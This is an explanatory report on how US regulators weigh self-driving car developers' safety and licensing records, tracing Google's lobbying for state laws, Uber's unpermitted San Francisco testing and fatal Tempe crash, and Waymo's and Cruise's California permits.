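# How compliance and safety records shape which self-driving car developers get approved

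## Who approves a self-driving car, and where a company's record counts

A self-driving car is a car driven by a computer system instead of a person. No single authority in the United States approves one. The federal government regulates the vehicle, states regulate how it drives on their roads, and state or local bodies regulate the taxi business, so a company that wants to carry passengers without a driver needs permission from several agencies. Most companies already have a safety record and a licensing history when they apply. The safety record consists of their crashes, system failures, traffic violations and recalls, relative to the miles driven. The licensing history covers the permits they sought, won, failed to get or lost, and why. Officials also remember which companies were candid with them after a crash.

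People who follow the industry disagree about how much this past matters, and they give three main answers.

Regulators tend to say that a clean record wins approval. Outsiders cannot judge driving software by looking at it, so they rely on what the cars have done and whether the company can be trusted to report it. Jonathan Morrison, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, takes this view. NHTSA (2026) told Congress that he thinks the benefits of automated cars depend on public trust, which "must be grounded in demonstrable safety".

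Others point out that a company can start in states where the law requires little, build up miles and paying customers there, and approach the stricter states later as an established business. Some states have courted companies by promoting their light requirements. In a December 2016 release quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Arizona Issues New Rules On Testing Self-Driving Cars*, Arizona's transportation department advertised that "there are no special permits or licensing required" to test in the state.

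The remaining answer is that technical ability, money and politics decide who gets approved, and conduct matters little. On this view, a company needs working software, the capital to build a fleet, and political support, or at least no determined opposition. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) describes how unions used worries about jobs, safety and local control to block bills. Legislation stalled in at least eight states that year. Such a bill covers every developer, regardless of its conduct. Politics can also favor one company, which is how Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) interprets a federal decision for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

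### Driver assistance and automated driving

People often misread companies' records because they confuse driver assistance with automated driving systems. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human supervises and remains responsible. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, with no human watching the road.

The engineering body SAE International rates vehicle automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and American regulators use its scale. Driver assistance stops at Level 2, where the technology needs human supervision "at all times", according to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when those conditions end. A Level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over as long as it stays inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, places, speeds, hours and weather in which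 the system is designed or permitted to drive. Robotaxis, which use an automated driving system to carry paying passengers, are Level 4. Nobody sells a Level 5 car, which could drive itself anywhere.

The distinction determines who needs permission. Carmakers have sold Level 2 features as ordinary equipment since the mid-2010s, while most of the state rules discussed below apply only when an automated driving system is driving. The distinction also affects how much a company's record shows about its system. A million crash-free miles under driver assistance don't show directly how the system would have done alone, because they are partly the result of the human's driving. The same is true of test miles with a safety driver, an employee in the car who can take over.

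### The federal government regulates the car

American carmakers approve their own cars by certifying that they meet federal safety standards, which cover brakes, lights, airbags and dozens of other items. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* states that the agency "does not certify any motor vehicles". NHTSA checks compliance afterwards, through a testing program it has run since 1968.

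In Europe, by contrast, authorities verify that a vehicle complies before the maker may market it, a system called type approval, as ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* explains. Morrison regards the American system as an advantage. As Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* recounts the argument, the United States allows a new technology "unless and until" it proves unsafe, then relies on broad recall powers to deal with it. NHTSA also defends self-certification as cheaper and quicker than government testing. The drawback is that some of the evidence about a new system has to come from its use among other people on public roads.

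The federal standards cover equipment, and none of them tests whether a self-driving car's software drives well. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), most Level 4 cars so far have met the standards by keeping a steering wheel and pedals. So a company that fits its system into such a car needs no federal permission to run it with no one inside. *An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities* (Balk, 2026), a presentation by NHTSA's acting head of automation safety, includes a flowchart in which only vehicles that fail to meet the standards go through the exemption process.

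This may change. In September 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promised the first safety standards for automated driving competency. But the lawyer Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, notes that the strategy is not binding and that NHTSA is still drafting the notice that comes before a proposed rule.

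One of the agency's two main tools is the federal exemption, which lets a company build as many as 2,500 vehicles a year that do not meet a particular standard. A robotaxi without a steering wheel needs an exemption, and in July 2026 Zoox became the first company to get one for commercial robotaxi service.

The other is the recall, in which a manufacturer must fix, at its own expense, a safety defect or a failure to meet a standard. For software, the remedy is sometimes an update sent over the air, so the cars need not leave the road for long. An investigation that might lead to a recall generally takes four to eighteen months. Much of the data comes from crash reports required by the Standing General Order, in force since 2021. Companies must report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver assistance system was running within 30 seconds of impact.

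### States regulate the driving

States license drivers, write traffic law, register vehicles and set insurance rules, but federal law limits their power to set safety standards for the vehicle itself. That division made sense while the driver was a person. In a robotaxi the driver is a piece of equipment, so the federal question of whether the car is safe and the state question of whether the driver is competent are about the same machine. Fischer reports that federal officials do not propose to change this division, though they accept that a traffic violation by an automated car may also be evidence of a defect. Congress could change it but has not done so. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) calls the result a "free-for-all" across every level of government.

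By June 2026, 43 states had passed laws on automated vehicles. California and Arizona show how far apart two neighbors can be.

California issues permits in stages. Under the rules in the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) publication *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to the DMV for commercial deployment. An ordinary-sized car must cover 50,000 miles in each testing phase. An American motorist drives about that far in four years, so meeting the requirement is stronger evidence that a company is serious than that its system is safe. The company must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It must report system failures, immobilized vehicles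 and hard braking as well as collisions. The table of state laws in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Highly automated vehicles* also lists a requirement for at least $5 million in liability insurance. To carry passengers and charge fares, the company then needs permits from the California Public Utilities Commission.

Arizona wants paperwork of a much lighter kind. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, a company may run cars with nobody inside once it has filed a plan for dealing with police and a written statement. The statement acknowledges that:

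- the car complies with federal law, including any exemption;
- it will bring itself to a safe state if the system fails;
- it can obey traffic law, and the company may receive the ticket if it does not;
- it meets the state's title, registration, licensing and insurance requirements.

The section sets no minimum mileage and requires no safety case or crash history. For testing with a safety driver, the Arizona Department of Transportation says on the form in its *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating with Driver* that it will reply within 24 to 48 hours. Tesla submitted a self-certification in September 2025 to begin testing with a safety driver around Phoenix, according to ABC15 Arizona's *Tesla gains ADOT approval to test autonomous vehicles in Arizona*.

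Arizona can still act later. The Arizona Revised Statutes' *28-9708. Enforcement* (2025) lets the department request information if a vehicle is likely to be in unsafe mechanical condition and likely to endanger people. If the department concludes that the danger is real, it sends a notice of intent to suspend or restrict the vehicle. The company can respond by certifying that it has corrected the problem. If it misses the deadline, or the department finds the certification untrue, the suspension or restriction takes effect. The state must lift it once it receives the required certification. So California requires a company to produce some record before it deploys, while in Arizona the record starts to matter once something has gone wrong, mostly to identify what the company has to fix.

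### How a record gets into a decision

A company's record matters most directly when it gives a regulator legal grounds to refuse, restrict or suspend a permit. How much of that record counts depends on the wording of each state's rules. Arizona's test concerns the condition of the vehicle, so dishonesty counts only if the company makes a false certification. Texas authorizes companies on a similar declaration and generally reserves enforcement for cases that risk serious injury or death. California's DMV has more options, including the operational restriction, which limits part of a permit without suspending it. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

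The same crash and mileage records can also serve as evidence that a system is safe, but this is harder to show than compliance. A company can have broken no rule and still have too few miles to prove its system is safe. The Congressional Research Service cites industry reviews of roughly 7 million driverless miles, which reported 85 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than for human drivers. It also cautions that the cars run only in limited areas and that a system may perform differently after a software update than it did when the data were collected.

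Regulators can also approve a company with conditions. In August 2026, the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) announced permission for three companies to carry paying passengers around Las Vegas. Tesla may run up to 5,000 cars in its first 12 months, while Waymo and a third applicant, Aviari, may run up to 1,000 each. These caps are poor evidence of how regulators judged past conduct, since Waymo had by then carried passengers without a driver for years longer than Tesla. They may reflect little more than what each applicant planned. The stronger constraint is probably the requirement for prior approval of any change to the operational design domain. Each time a company wants to add streets or driving conditions, it has to go back to officials who have seen how it operated under its existing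 approval.

City officials don't issue permits, but they can make them easier or harder to get. They often have little formal power over robotaxis, so they take their complaints elsewhere. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) traces the city's complaints to traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during power outages. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that San Diego transportation officials called for more local control after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station.

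One company's conduct can affect how every developer is regulated. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* describes a letter from NHTSA telling the whole industry to deal better with police and fire crews, and a bill in Congress that would set minimum standards for doing so. Washington, D.C., which does not yet allow driverless operation, is considering a permit law that would cap vehicle numbers, even for a newcomer with a spotless record. The law's sponsor wants the city to learn from places that allowed driverless cars earlier.

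Business partners and customers make their own judgments. Nevada's permits cover the area around the Las Vegas airport, but no robotaxi may serve the airport until the county's aviation department agrees. An insurer asked to write a $5 million policy has good reason to study the applicant's claims history. Riders' judgments are harder to gauge. Surveys by the research firm J.D. Power found that confidence in highly automated vehicles fell from 2022 to 2023 and recovered slightly in 2024. A rider who has lost confidence in a company can book a different car.

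## Google asked for rules and Uber drove without a permit, 2010 to 2020

Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, built up a driving record before any state offered permits for self-driving cars. By January 2011 its cars had covered more than 100,000 miles in California with a safety driver behind the wheel. The Associated Press later described driverless cars as "almost certainly" illegal at the time (*How Google got states to legalize driverless cars*, 2014), but the legal scholar Calo knew of no law that prohibited them (*Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law*, 2011).

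Google, like Uber a few years later, began testing before it dealt with the law. Unlike Uber, it did not ignore a permit requirement, because none existed yet, and it soon asked states to create one. It worried that if lawmakers first took an interest after a bad accident, they could set the technology back by years.

### Google helps write the first laws

The campaign began at a Las Vegas trade show in January 2011, where David Goldwater, a Nevada legislator turned lobbyist, advised Anthony Levandowski, one of the Google project's leaders, to avoid California's difficult politics and start in Nevada. Nevada's legislature preferred light regulation. Google hired Goldwater. The bill passed 36 to 6 in the Assembly and 20 to 1 in the Senate, and the governor signed it in June 2011. The law required Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles to write safety and performance standards and to choose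 areas for testing. According to Motor Authority, Google had also asked for an exemption to let people text from the driver's seat of an autonomous car.

Google then helped write the rules. Its lawyer David Estrada traveled to Carson City for the drafting meetings, and the department's head, Bruce Breslow, credited him with making the regulations far shorter and less burdensome. Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, watched Google answer the carmakers' suggestions at one session while the officials listened. He told the Associated Press that it "wasn't always clear who was leading."

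Google repeated the approach in California. State senator Alex Padilla agreed to sponsor a bill in January 2012. He used Nevada's law to persuade colleagues, who did not want a flagship company to move jobs out of the state. Howard Posner, the bill's committee analyst, objected that it would allow cars with nobody inside before the technology was ready. Padilla kept the provision, and Posner concluded that Google had insisted on it. Governor Jerry Brown signed the law at Google's headquarters in September 2012.

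Google's safety record probably mattered less here than its lobbying. Google reported the mileage itself, and no agency had a way to check it. The politicians who supported the bills had taken test rides and heard about lives saved and jobs created. A serious crash in those first 100,000 miles might well have ended the campaign, so the record helped mainly because it contained nothing alarming.

California's testing rules, adopted in 2014, required permit holders to report every crash and every time a person took control during testing, and the state published the reports. By December 2016 the state had issued permits to 20 companies, including Google, according to the Reuters report *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016), published in Fortune.

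### Otto's unlicensed truck

Levandowski left Google and co-founded Otto, a company developing self-driving trucks. In May 2016 Otto released a video of a truck on a Nevada highway with nobody in the driver's seat. Nevada required a special license and people in the cab for such a test. Otto had decided that a month was too long to spend on licensing, testing and modifications, according to Engadget's *Uber's self-driving car partner skirted state rules to get noticed* (2016).

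The department had warned Otto that the run would violate its regulations. Afterwards, one official called it "illegal" and threatened to shut down the state's autonomous vehicle program, according to CDLLife's account of an investigation by the magazine Backchannel. But the rules, which Levandowski had helped shape while at Google, carried no serious penalties.

Otto's defense was that someone was still monitoring the truck. In Stanford CIS's *How Otto defied Nevada and scored a $680 million payout from Uber*, Calo doubts that monitoring counts when nobody is in the driver's seat, since other testers kept a person there. Smith adds that if the autonomous vehicle law didn't apply, ordinary distracted-driving laws might.

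Uber bought Otto that August, even though Otto had broken Nevada's rules, and put Levandowski in charge of its self-driving program. Press reports valued the deal at $680 million, though IEEE Spectrum's *By Firing Anthony Levandowski, Uber Got Otto on the Cheap* argues that Uber eventually paid much less. Levandowski had taken part in Google's requests for regulation before he refused to comply with it at Uber, which complicates the contrast between the two companies.

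### A week in San Francisco

On December 14, 2016, Uber began offering rides in San Francisco without a testing permit, using a handful of self-driving Volvos, each with an employee behind the wheel. California's DMV had raised the permit issue months earlier. In September emails that TechYes reproduced, Uber's Levandowski told the department's lawyer, Brian Soublet, that getting a permit would reinforce "the misperception that we are an AV" (autonomous vehicle).

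California required a permit for a vehicle whose technology could drive it "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". Uber argued that this definition did not cover its cars because they were not yet good enough to drive unmonitored. In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, Levandowski compared them to Teslas running Autopilot, a driver assistance feature that thousands of Bay Area motorists used without a permit.

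Smith thought a lawyer could defend Uber's interpretation based on the statute's wording, and recalled discussing the same argument in 2012, when the legislature was drafting the law. But the interpretation made little sense given the permit system, which required companies to keep a human ready to take control during testing. If Uber were right, a company would need a permit only once its cars no longer needed that human. The comparison with Tesla was also weak, because Tesla sold Autopilot as an aid to drivers, while Uber was developing a system to replace them and had hired people to supervise it in the meantime.

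The permit Uber refused to get cost $150 and required proof of insurance and a human who could take over. The state could have issued one within 72 hours, according to The Drive's *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet*. On the day of the launch, Soublet told Uber that the launch would have been lawful with a permit, as quoted in Transport Topics' *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal*. Levandowski called the refusal a matter of principle and said that "science and logic needs to trump blind compliance". *Uber self-driving cars hit the streets of San Francisco* (Pritchard and Liedtke, 2016) pointed out that the refusal also gave Uber a commercial advantage, because without a permit it did not have to publish its crashes or its safety drivers' interventions.

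The public soon had reason to want that information. On launch day, a taxi's dashboard camera filmed one of the Volvos running a red light. Uber blamed the human driver, according to *Uber's Self-Driving Car Ran a Red Light in San Francisco* (Worland, 2016). Two months later, The New York Times obtained internal documents and spoke to two employees, who contradicted this. The car had been driving itself, and Uber's mapping software had failed to recognize at least six red lights in the city, according to *Uber's Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights* (Morris, 2017). Uber replied that the driver had had time to intervene and failed to, a response that SFist (2017) treated as spin.

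A permit might not have exposed the problem. The reporting rules covered crashes and takeovers, so if a car ran a light without hitting anything and its safety driver didn't take over, the incident might not have appeared in the reports. The episode is still evidence about Uber's candor, because the company had blamed an employee for an error that its own documents attributed to the software.

Uber kept the cars running after the DMV ordered it to stop. On December 16, Neri and Tigno (2016), lawyers in the state attorney general's office, threatened to seek an injunction. On December 21, after Uber met officials from the DMV and the attorney general's office, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. It said it had issued them improperly because Uber had not marked the cars as test vehicles. *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (Schneider, 2016) quotes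 Uber's announcement that it had stopped the pilot and was looking for somewhere else to use the cars. The revocation took the cars off the road, and no court ever ruled on the definition.

The California DMV did not hold the episode against Uber for long. KQED reported that on the day of the revocation the agency's director, Jean Shiomoto, offered to expedite a permit application. Uber moved its cars to Arizona, which was advertising that same month that it required no permits, and lost only three months of testing in California before getting a permit there in March 2017.

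### Why the ride-hailing method failed

Uber had reason to think it might win. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, legal scholars Pollman and Barry (2017) apply the title phrase to companies whose business plans rely heavily on getting the law changed. Such a company may lobby, but it may also start operating where the law is unclear, grow "too big to ban" before officials respond, and call on its customers for political support when they do. Pollman and Barry think this suits well-funded, scalable and well-connected businesses.

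Ride-hailing suited the method well. An app could add thousands of drivers and passengers in a city within months, using cars that the drivers already owned. By the time officials considered a ban, it would have deprived many voters of income or a convenient service. According to Pollman and Barry, Uber rallied both drivers and passengers to pressure politicians and regulators. In New York, Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the company's growth but dropped the proposal after a barrage of negative advertisements and pranks inside the app, an episode described in TechYes (2016) during the San Francisco dispute.

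The self-driving launch had powerful supporters, but almost no one relied on the service. Gavin Newsom, then California's lieutenant governor, took a ride and tweeted about it, according to JD Supra. But when the cars left the road a week later, passengers could still order an ordinary Uber at the same price, and no independent drivers lost work. Uber owned the vehicles, and the state could cancel all 16 registrations at once, which it could hardly have done to thousands of private cars. Twenty companies already held the permit, so Uber could not easily present the requirement as a ban on innovation.

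Google also fits Pollman and Barry's definition. It needed a change in the law to sell its product, and it used money and influence to get one. Unlike Uber, it waited for the change before offering rides to the public. Google could wait because its advertising business paid for the research. Uber had more reason to hurry because a rival with robotaxis might undercut its existing business, which depended on human drivers.

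### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on a route that Uber's fleet had covered about 50,000 times. Its only safety driver was streaming a television show on a phone.

The fullest account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. The following timeline is from its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The speed limit was 45 mph.

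| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Predicted no path; judged her outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Switched between stationary and moving along the next lane |
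| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Recognized an emergency; began suppressing its braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Safety driver took the wheel |

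The sensors had therefore detected her in good time, but the software failed to predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement and handled her as a new object. It treated any object of unknown type with no history as stationary. The software could assign a bicycle or a vehicle the goal of continuing along its lane, but it had no equivalent goal for a pedestrian crossing mid-block. So for more than four seconds it tracked her walking steadily toward the car's lane but did not predict that she would enter it.

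The software then applied Uber's emergency rules, which covered any situation that called for braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about 0.71 g, or for applying the brakes more abruptly than a set limit. When it detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the safety driver to act, but it did not warn the driver during that second. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. If braking within the limits still could not prevent a collision after the delay, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

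Removing the one-second delay, the best-known detail of the crash, would probably not have prevented the collision by itself. When the software recognized the danger, stopping in time already required harder braking than Uber allowed. An immediate alert would have given the safety driver an extra second. The larger errors were the software's failure to predict the collision for four seconds and the decision not to brake hard when a crash was certain.

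The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever its automated driving system was on. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the braking system could not prioritize one set of commands over another. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with the factory system active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its model assumed perfectly working sensors, but a British testing organization, Thatcham Research, found in a track reconstruction that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. Uber had fixed the interference by the time it resumed testing nine months after the crash. It changed its own radars' frequency and kept Volvo's braking on.

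### Failures of supervision at Uber and in Arizona

The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. The driver had spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down, and had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin responding in time to prevent the crash. The investigators also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as a contributing factor.

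They did not accept that this excused the company. People watch a machine less closely the more reliably it works, which the NTSB calls automation complacency, and it found that Uber had done little to guard against this. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record the system's behavior. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, including Cruise, put two people in each car.

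Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible solely for safety. The head of operations handled safety as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management. Cameras filmed the safety drivers, but supervisors seldom looked at the footage, even though Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018 and fired nine of them. Uber never caught the driver in Tempe, who had received an award for good performance a few months earlier.

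A regulator could not have spotted these problems from Uber's earlier crash record, which showed mostly other people's mistakes. From September 2016 until the Tempe crash, Uber's cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the Uber in 33 of them, the Uber hit a bent post in one and a parked car in another, and a pedestrian vandalized a stationary Uber in the other two. The phone violations and the missing safety plan were better evidence of danger, but Arizona did not require Uber to disclose either.

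Uber had shown Arizona almost nothing. The state allowed testing under executive orders from its governor, and the latest, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement only from companies running cars with nobody inside. Uber's cars always had someone inside, so it filed neither a statement nor an application. The NTSB named the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight as another contributing factor. It recommended that the state require each developer to submit a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive safety drivers, and that a group of experts review the plan before testing. Twenty months after the crash, Arizona had changed nothing, and another company could still test as Uber had. Arizona's current form for tests with a safety driver still falls far short of an expert review.

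In both San Francisco and Tempe, Uber removed a check that slowed it down. But the two episodes do not establish that a company willing to ignore a $150 permit is likely to neglect safety, because Uber had fired Levandowski in the meantime and one company's history cannot show a general pattern. California's permit system also did not identify the problem. Although California was the stricter state, Uber held a permit there from March 2017 while it still had no safety division. The NTSB lists San Francisco among the five places where Uber was testing at the time of the Tempe crash. The NTSB also acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured whether rules like California's made testing safer.

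### Permits lost and regained

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered a suspension a week later, on March 26, so at first the order only prevented Uber from resuming. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May.

Uber let its California permit expire at the end of March. The DMV had offered to speed up Uber's paperwork after the San Francisco dispute, but it now told the company that any new application would have to address the investigations of the Arizona crash.

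Pennsylvania, where Uber's self-driving unit had its headquarters, had no testing guidance before the Tempe crash. It published some in July 2018, and members of the task force that wrote it told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced them. Applicants had to describe how they trained safety drivers and dealt with fatigue and inattention. To test above 25 mph, they needed either a second person in the front or enhanced training for a single safety driver. Applying was voluntary, but all six developers in the state applied, and officials asked each for more information before approving it.

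Uber received its Pennsylvania permit and resumed testing on December 20, 2018. By then it had a separate safety department, two employees in every car and a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. The software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and it no longer suppressed emergency braking. Uber reported that in a simulation of the Tempe crash, a September 2018 version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The simulation is weak evidence that the system was safer in general, because the engineers knew which situation the software would face.

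In November 2019, eleven months after it resumed testing, Uber was still voluntarily limiting its tests to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh offices, at no more than 25 mph. Before the crash, it had run 40 cars in the Tempe area alone. Meanwhile, Waymo had received California's first permit to test with nobody in the car.

In February 2020, nearly two years after Uber's old permit lapsed, California gave the company a new one for testing with safety drivers. Both states that reviewed Uber after the fatality thus let it back on their roads after seeing extensive changes. They were approving supervised tests, which are much easier to get approved than a driverless taxi service.

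### Why Uber gave up

In December 2020 Uber agreed to hand its self-driving unit to Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks and cars. Uber received Aurora shares and invested $400 million of its own in the company, so it was paying to keep a stake in the technology while Aurora took over the work. Accounts such as Everything-PR's *Uber's Self-Driving Arc* (2017) put the price at $4 billion, which makes the deal sound more lucrative than it was.

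No regulator forced Uber to make the deal. It held permits in Pennsylvania and California at the time, so the loss of its license cannot be the direct cause. Because of the crash, Uber lost nine months of road testing and its largest test site, then drove slowly around Pittsburgh for at least a year. The crash also led Uber to start building a safety management system, a company-wide method of finding and controlling risks, which it expected to finish in about 2024.

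Uber's software had performed poorly before the fatal crash, missing red lights in San Francisco. Days after the crash, The New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions by safety drivers, while Waymo reported about 5,600 miles between interventions in California. Companies count interventions differently and drive on different roads, but those differences can hardly explain a gap of several hundredfold.

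Uber's self-driving work was also expensive. The Tempe site alone employed 254 safety drivers for its 40 cars. Uber told investors that it spent $457 million in 2018 on research into self-driving cars and other experimental transport, though it tested on public roads for less than three months that year. In February 2018 it also gave Waymo $245 million in shares to settle a lawsuit over trade secrets. When the pandemic cut demand for its ordinary rides in 2020, Uber, which had never made a steady profit, had to choose which parts of its business to keep.

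Most likely, weak technology and its cost would eventually have forced Uber to stop developing self-driving cars, and the crash made this happen sooner. A company with Waymo's software and Google's money might have survived two lost years, but Uber was already behind, and each month of delay cost it more money. Uber has since offered its app to other developers as a way to find passengers, and those developers are responsible for getting the permits.

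## Waymo and Cruise seek California's permits, 2018 to August 2023

While Uber was driving its one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, Waymo and Cruise were seeking permits in California. Waymo had been testing in the state for about a decade, longer than Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors bought in 2016. Waymo got permission to test without a safety driver two years before Cruise did, but Cruise was the first to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco.

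### Two agencies, several permits

California's 2014 rules covered only cars with a safety driver. New rules that took effect on April 2, 2018, added DMV permits for driverless testing and for commercial deployment.

To get a deployment permit, a company had to show that it was insured, define its operational design domain, and write a plan telling police and firefighters how to deal with its cars (California DMV, 2021). It also had to verify that the system could follow traffic law, and certify that it had tested the cars and was satisfied that they were safe. California set no minimum mileage until 2026, so the DMV relied a good deal on each company's judgment of its own system.

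The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also licenses limousines and ride-hailing companies, created pilot programs in 2018 that let companies carry passengers for free, with or without a safety driver, and deployment programs in 2020 that let them charge. A company that wanted to charge for driverless rides first needed a DMV deployment permit and at least 30 days of driving on California roads after receiving it. It also had to submit a passenger safety plan explaining, for example, how riders would find the right car, reach the company during a trip and stay safe if someone threatened them. If the DMV suspended or revoked a company's permit, its CPUC permission stopped automatically.

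Companies still seek approval from both the DMV and the CPUC. In August 2026, a CPUC manager ruled on an updated passenger safety plan that Waymo filed because the DMV had approved a larger driverless service area (Huneycutt, 2026).

The table shows when each company received its main permissions. The dates come from the DMV's release, the commission's resolutions and CPUC (2022), which announced the first permits to charge for rides with a safety driver.

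| Permission | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| DMV: test with a safety driver | 2014 | 2015 |
| DMV: test without a safety driver | October 2018 | October 2020 |
| DMV: deployment | September 30, 2021 | September 30, 2021 |
| CPUC: charge for rides with a safety driver | February 28, 2022 | February 28, 2022 |
| CPUC: charge for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco | Did not apply | June 2, 2022 |
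| CPUC: charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour | August 10, 2023 | August 10, 2023 |

### Why Cruise could charge first

Cruise's deployment permit of September 2021 let it run cars with nobody inside in parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and at no more than 30 mph. Waymo's permit, issued the same month, let it use roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, but Insurance Journal (2021) reported that the permit was for cars with safety drivers.

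Cruise applied to the CPUC for permission to charge for driverless rides on November 5, 2021, five weeks after the DMV's decision and almost as soon as the 30-day rule allowed. Waymo applied on December 12, 2022. The commission took about seven months to approve Cruise and eight to approve Waymo, so Waymo was approved 14 months after Cruise almost entirely because it applied 13 months later.

Cruise had very little passenger experience when it won its permit. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) reports that self-driving cars had covered fewer than 2 million miles in the state's pilot programs, and that Cruise accounted for less than 1 percent of them, or under 20,000 miles. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance asked the commission to refuse the permit until more data existed. The commission replied that its rules did not base approval on mileage. Its staff admitted they could not say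 whether the cars' safety benefits outweighed their risks.

The small size of Cruise's request helped it more than its record did. Cruise proposed to run up to 30 cars overnight, outside the dense downtown, away from light rail and never in heavy rain or fog. The commission reasoned that these limits kept the risk low, and required Cruise to submit a new safety plan before changing the hours, streets, speeds or weather conditions. It refused a request from four cities to also require a new plan before Cruise added cars.

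Waymo, by contrast, logged more than 13 million test miles and collected seven approvals between 2014 and 2023, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock* (2026). Waymo (2018) described the driverless testing permit it received that year as the product of nearly ten years of testing in California. The CPUC could not give Waymo priority for its long record, because the commission checked each application against a list of requirements that did not include mileage.

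Waymo may not have lost much by waiting. Cruise's head start was a small night service, and Waymo had been running a paid driverless service in the Phoenix suburbs since 2020. When Waymo applied in California, it asked for the whole city at all hours and got it on the same day as Cruise. The reason for the wait is not clear from the dates. Waymo may have been cautious, or its software may have needed longer to handle a whole city by day without a driver.

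### How Pony.ai lost two permits

Pony.ai, a Toyota-backed developer working in California and China, was the eighth company to receive a DMV permit for driverless testing in California and, six months later, the first to have one suspended, according to the South China Morning Post's *California suspends Pony.ai's driverless testing permit after solo collision*.

On October 28, 2021, one of its cars turned right in Fremont and hit a center divider and a traffic sign. Nobody was hurt, and no other vehicle was involved. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), a diagnostic check compared two measures of the car's location while it was moving. The check mistook a tiny rounding error for a real mismatch and shut down the automated driving system. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car rolled into the sign.

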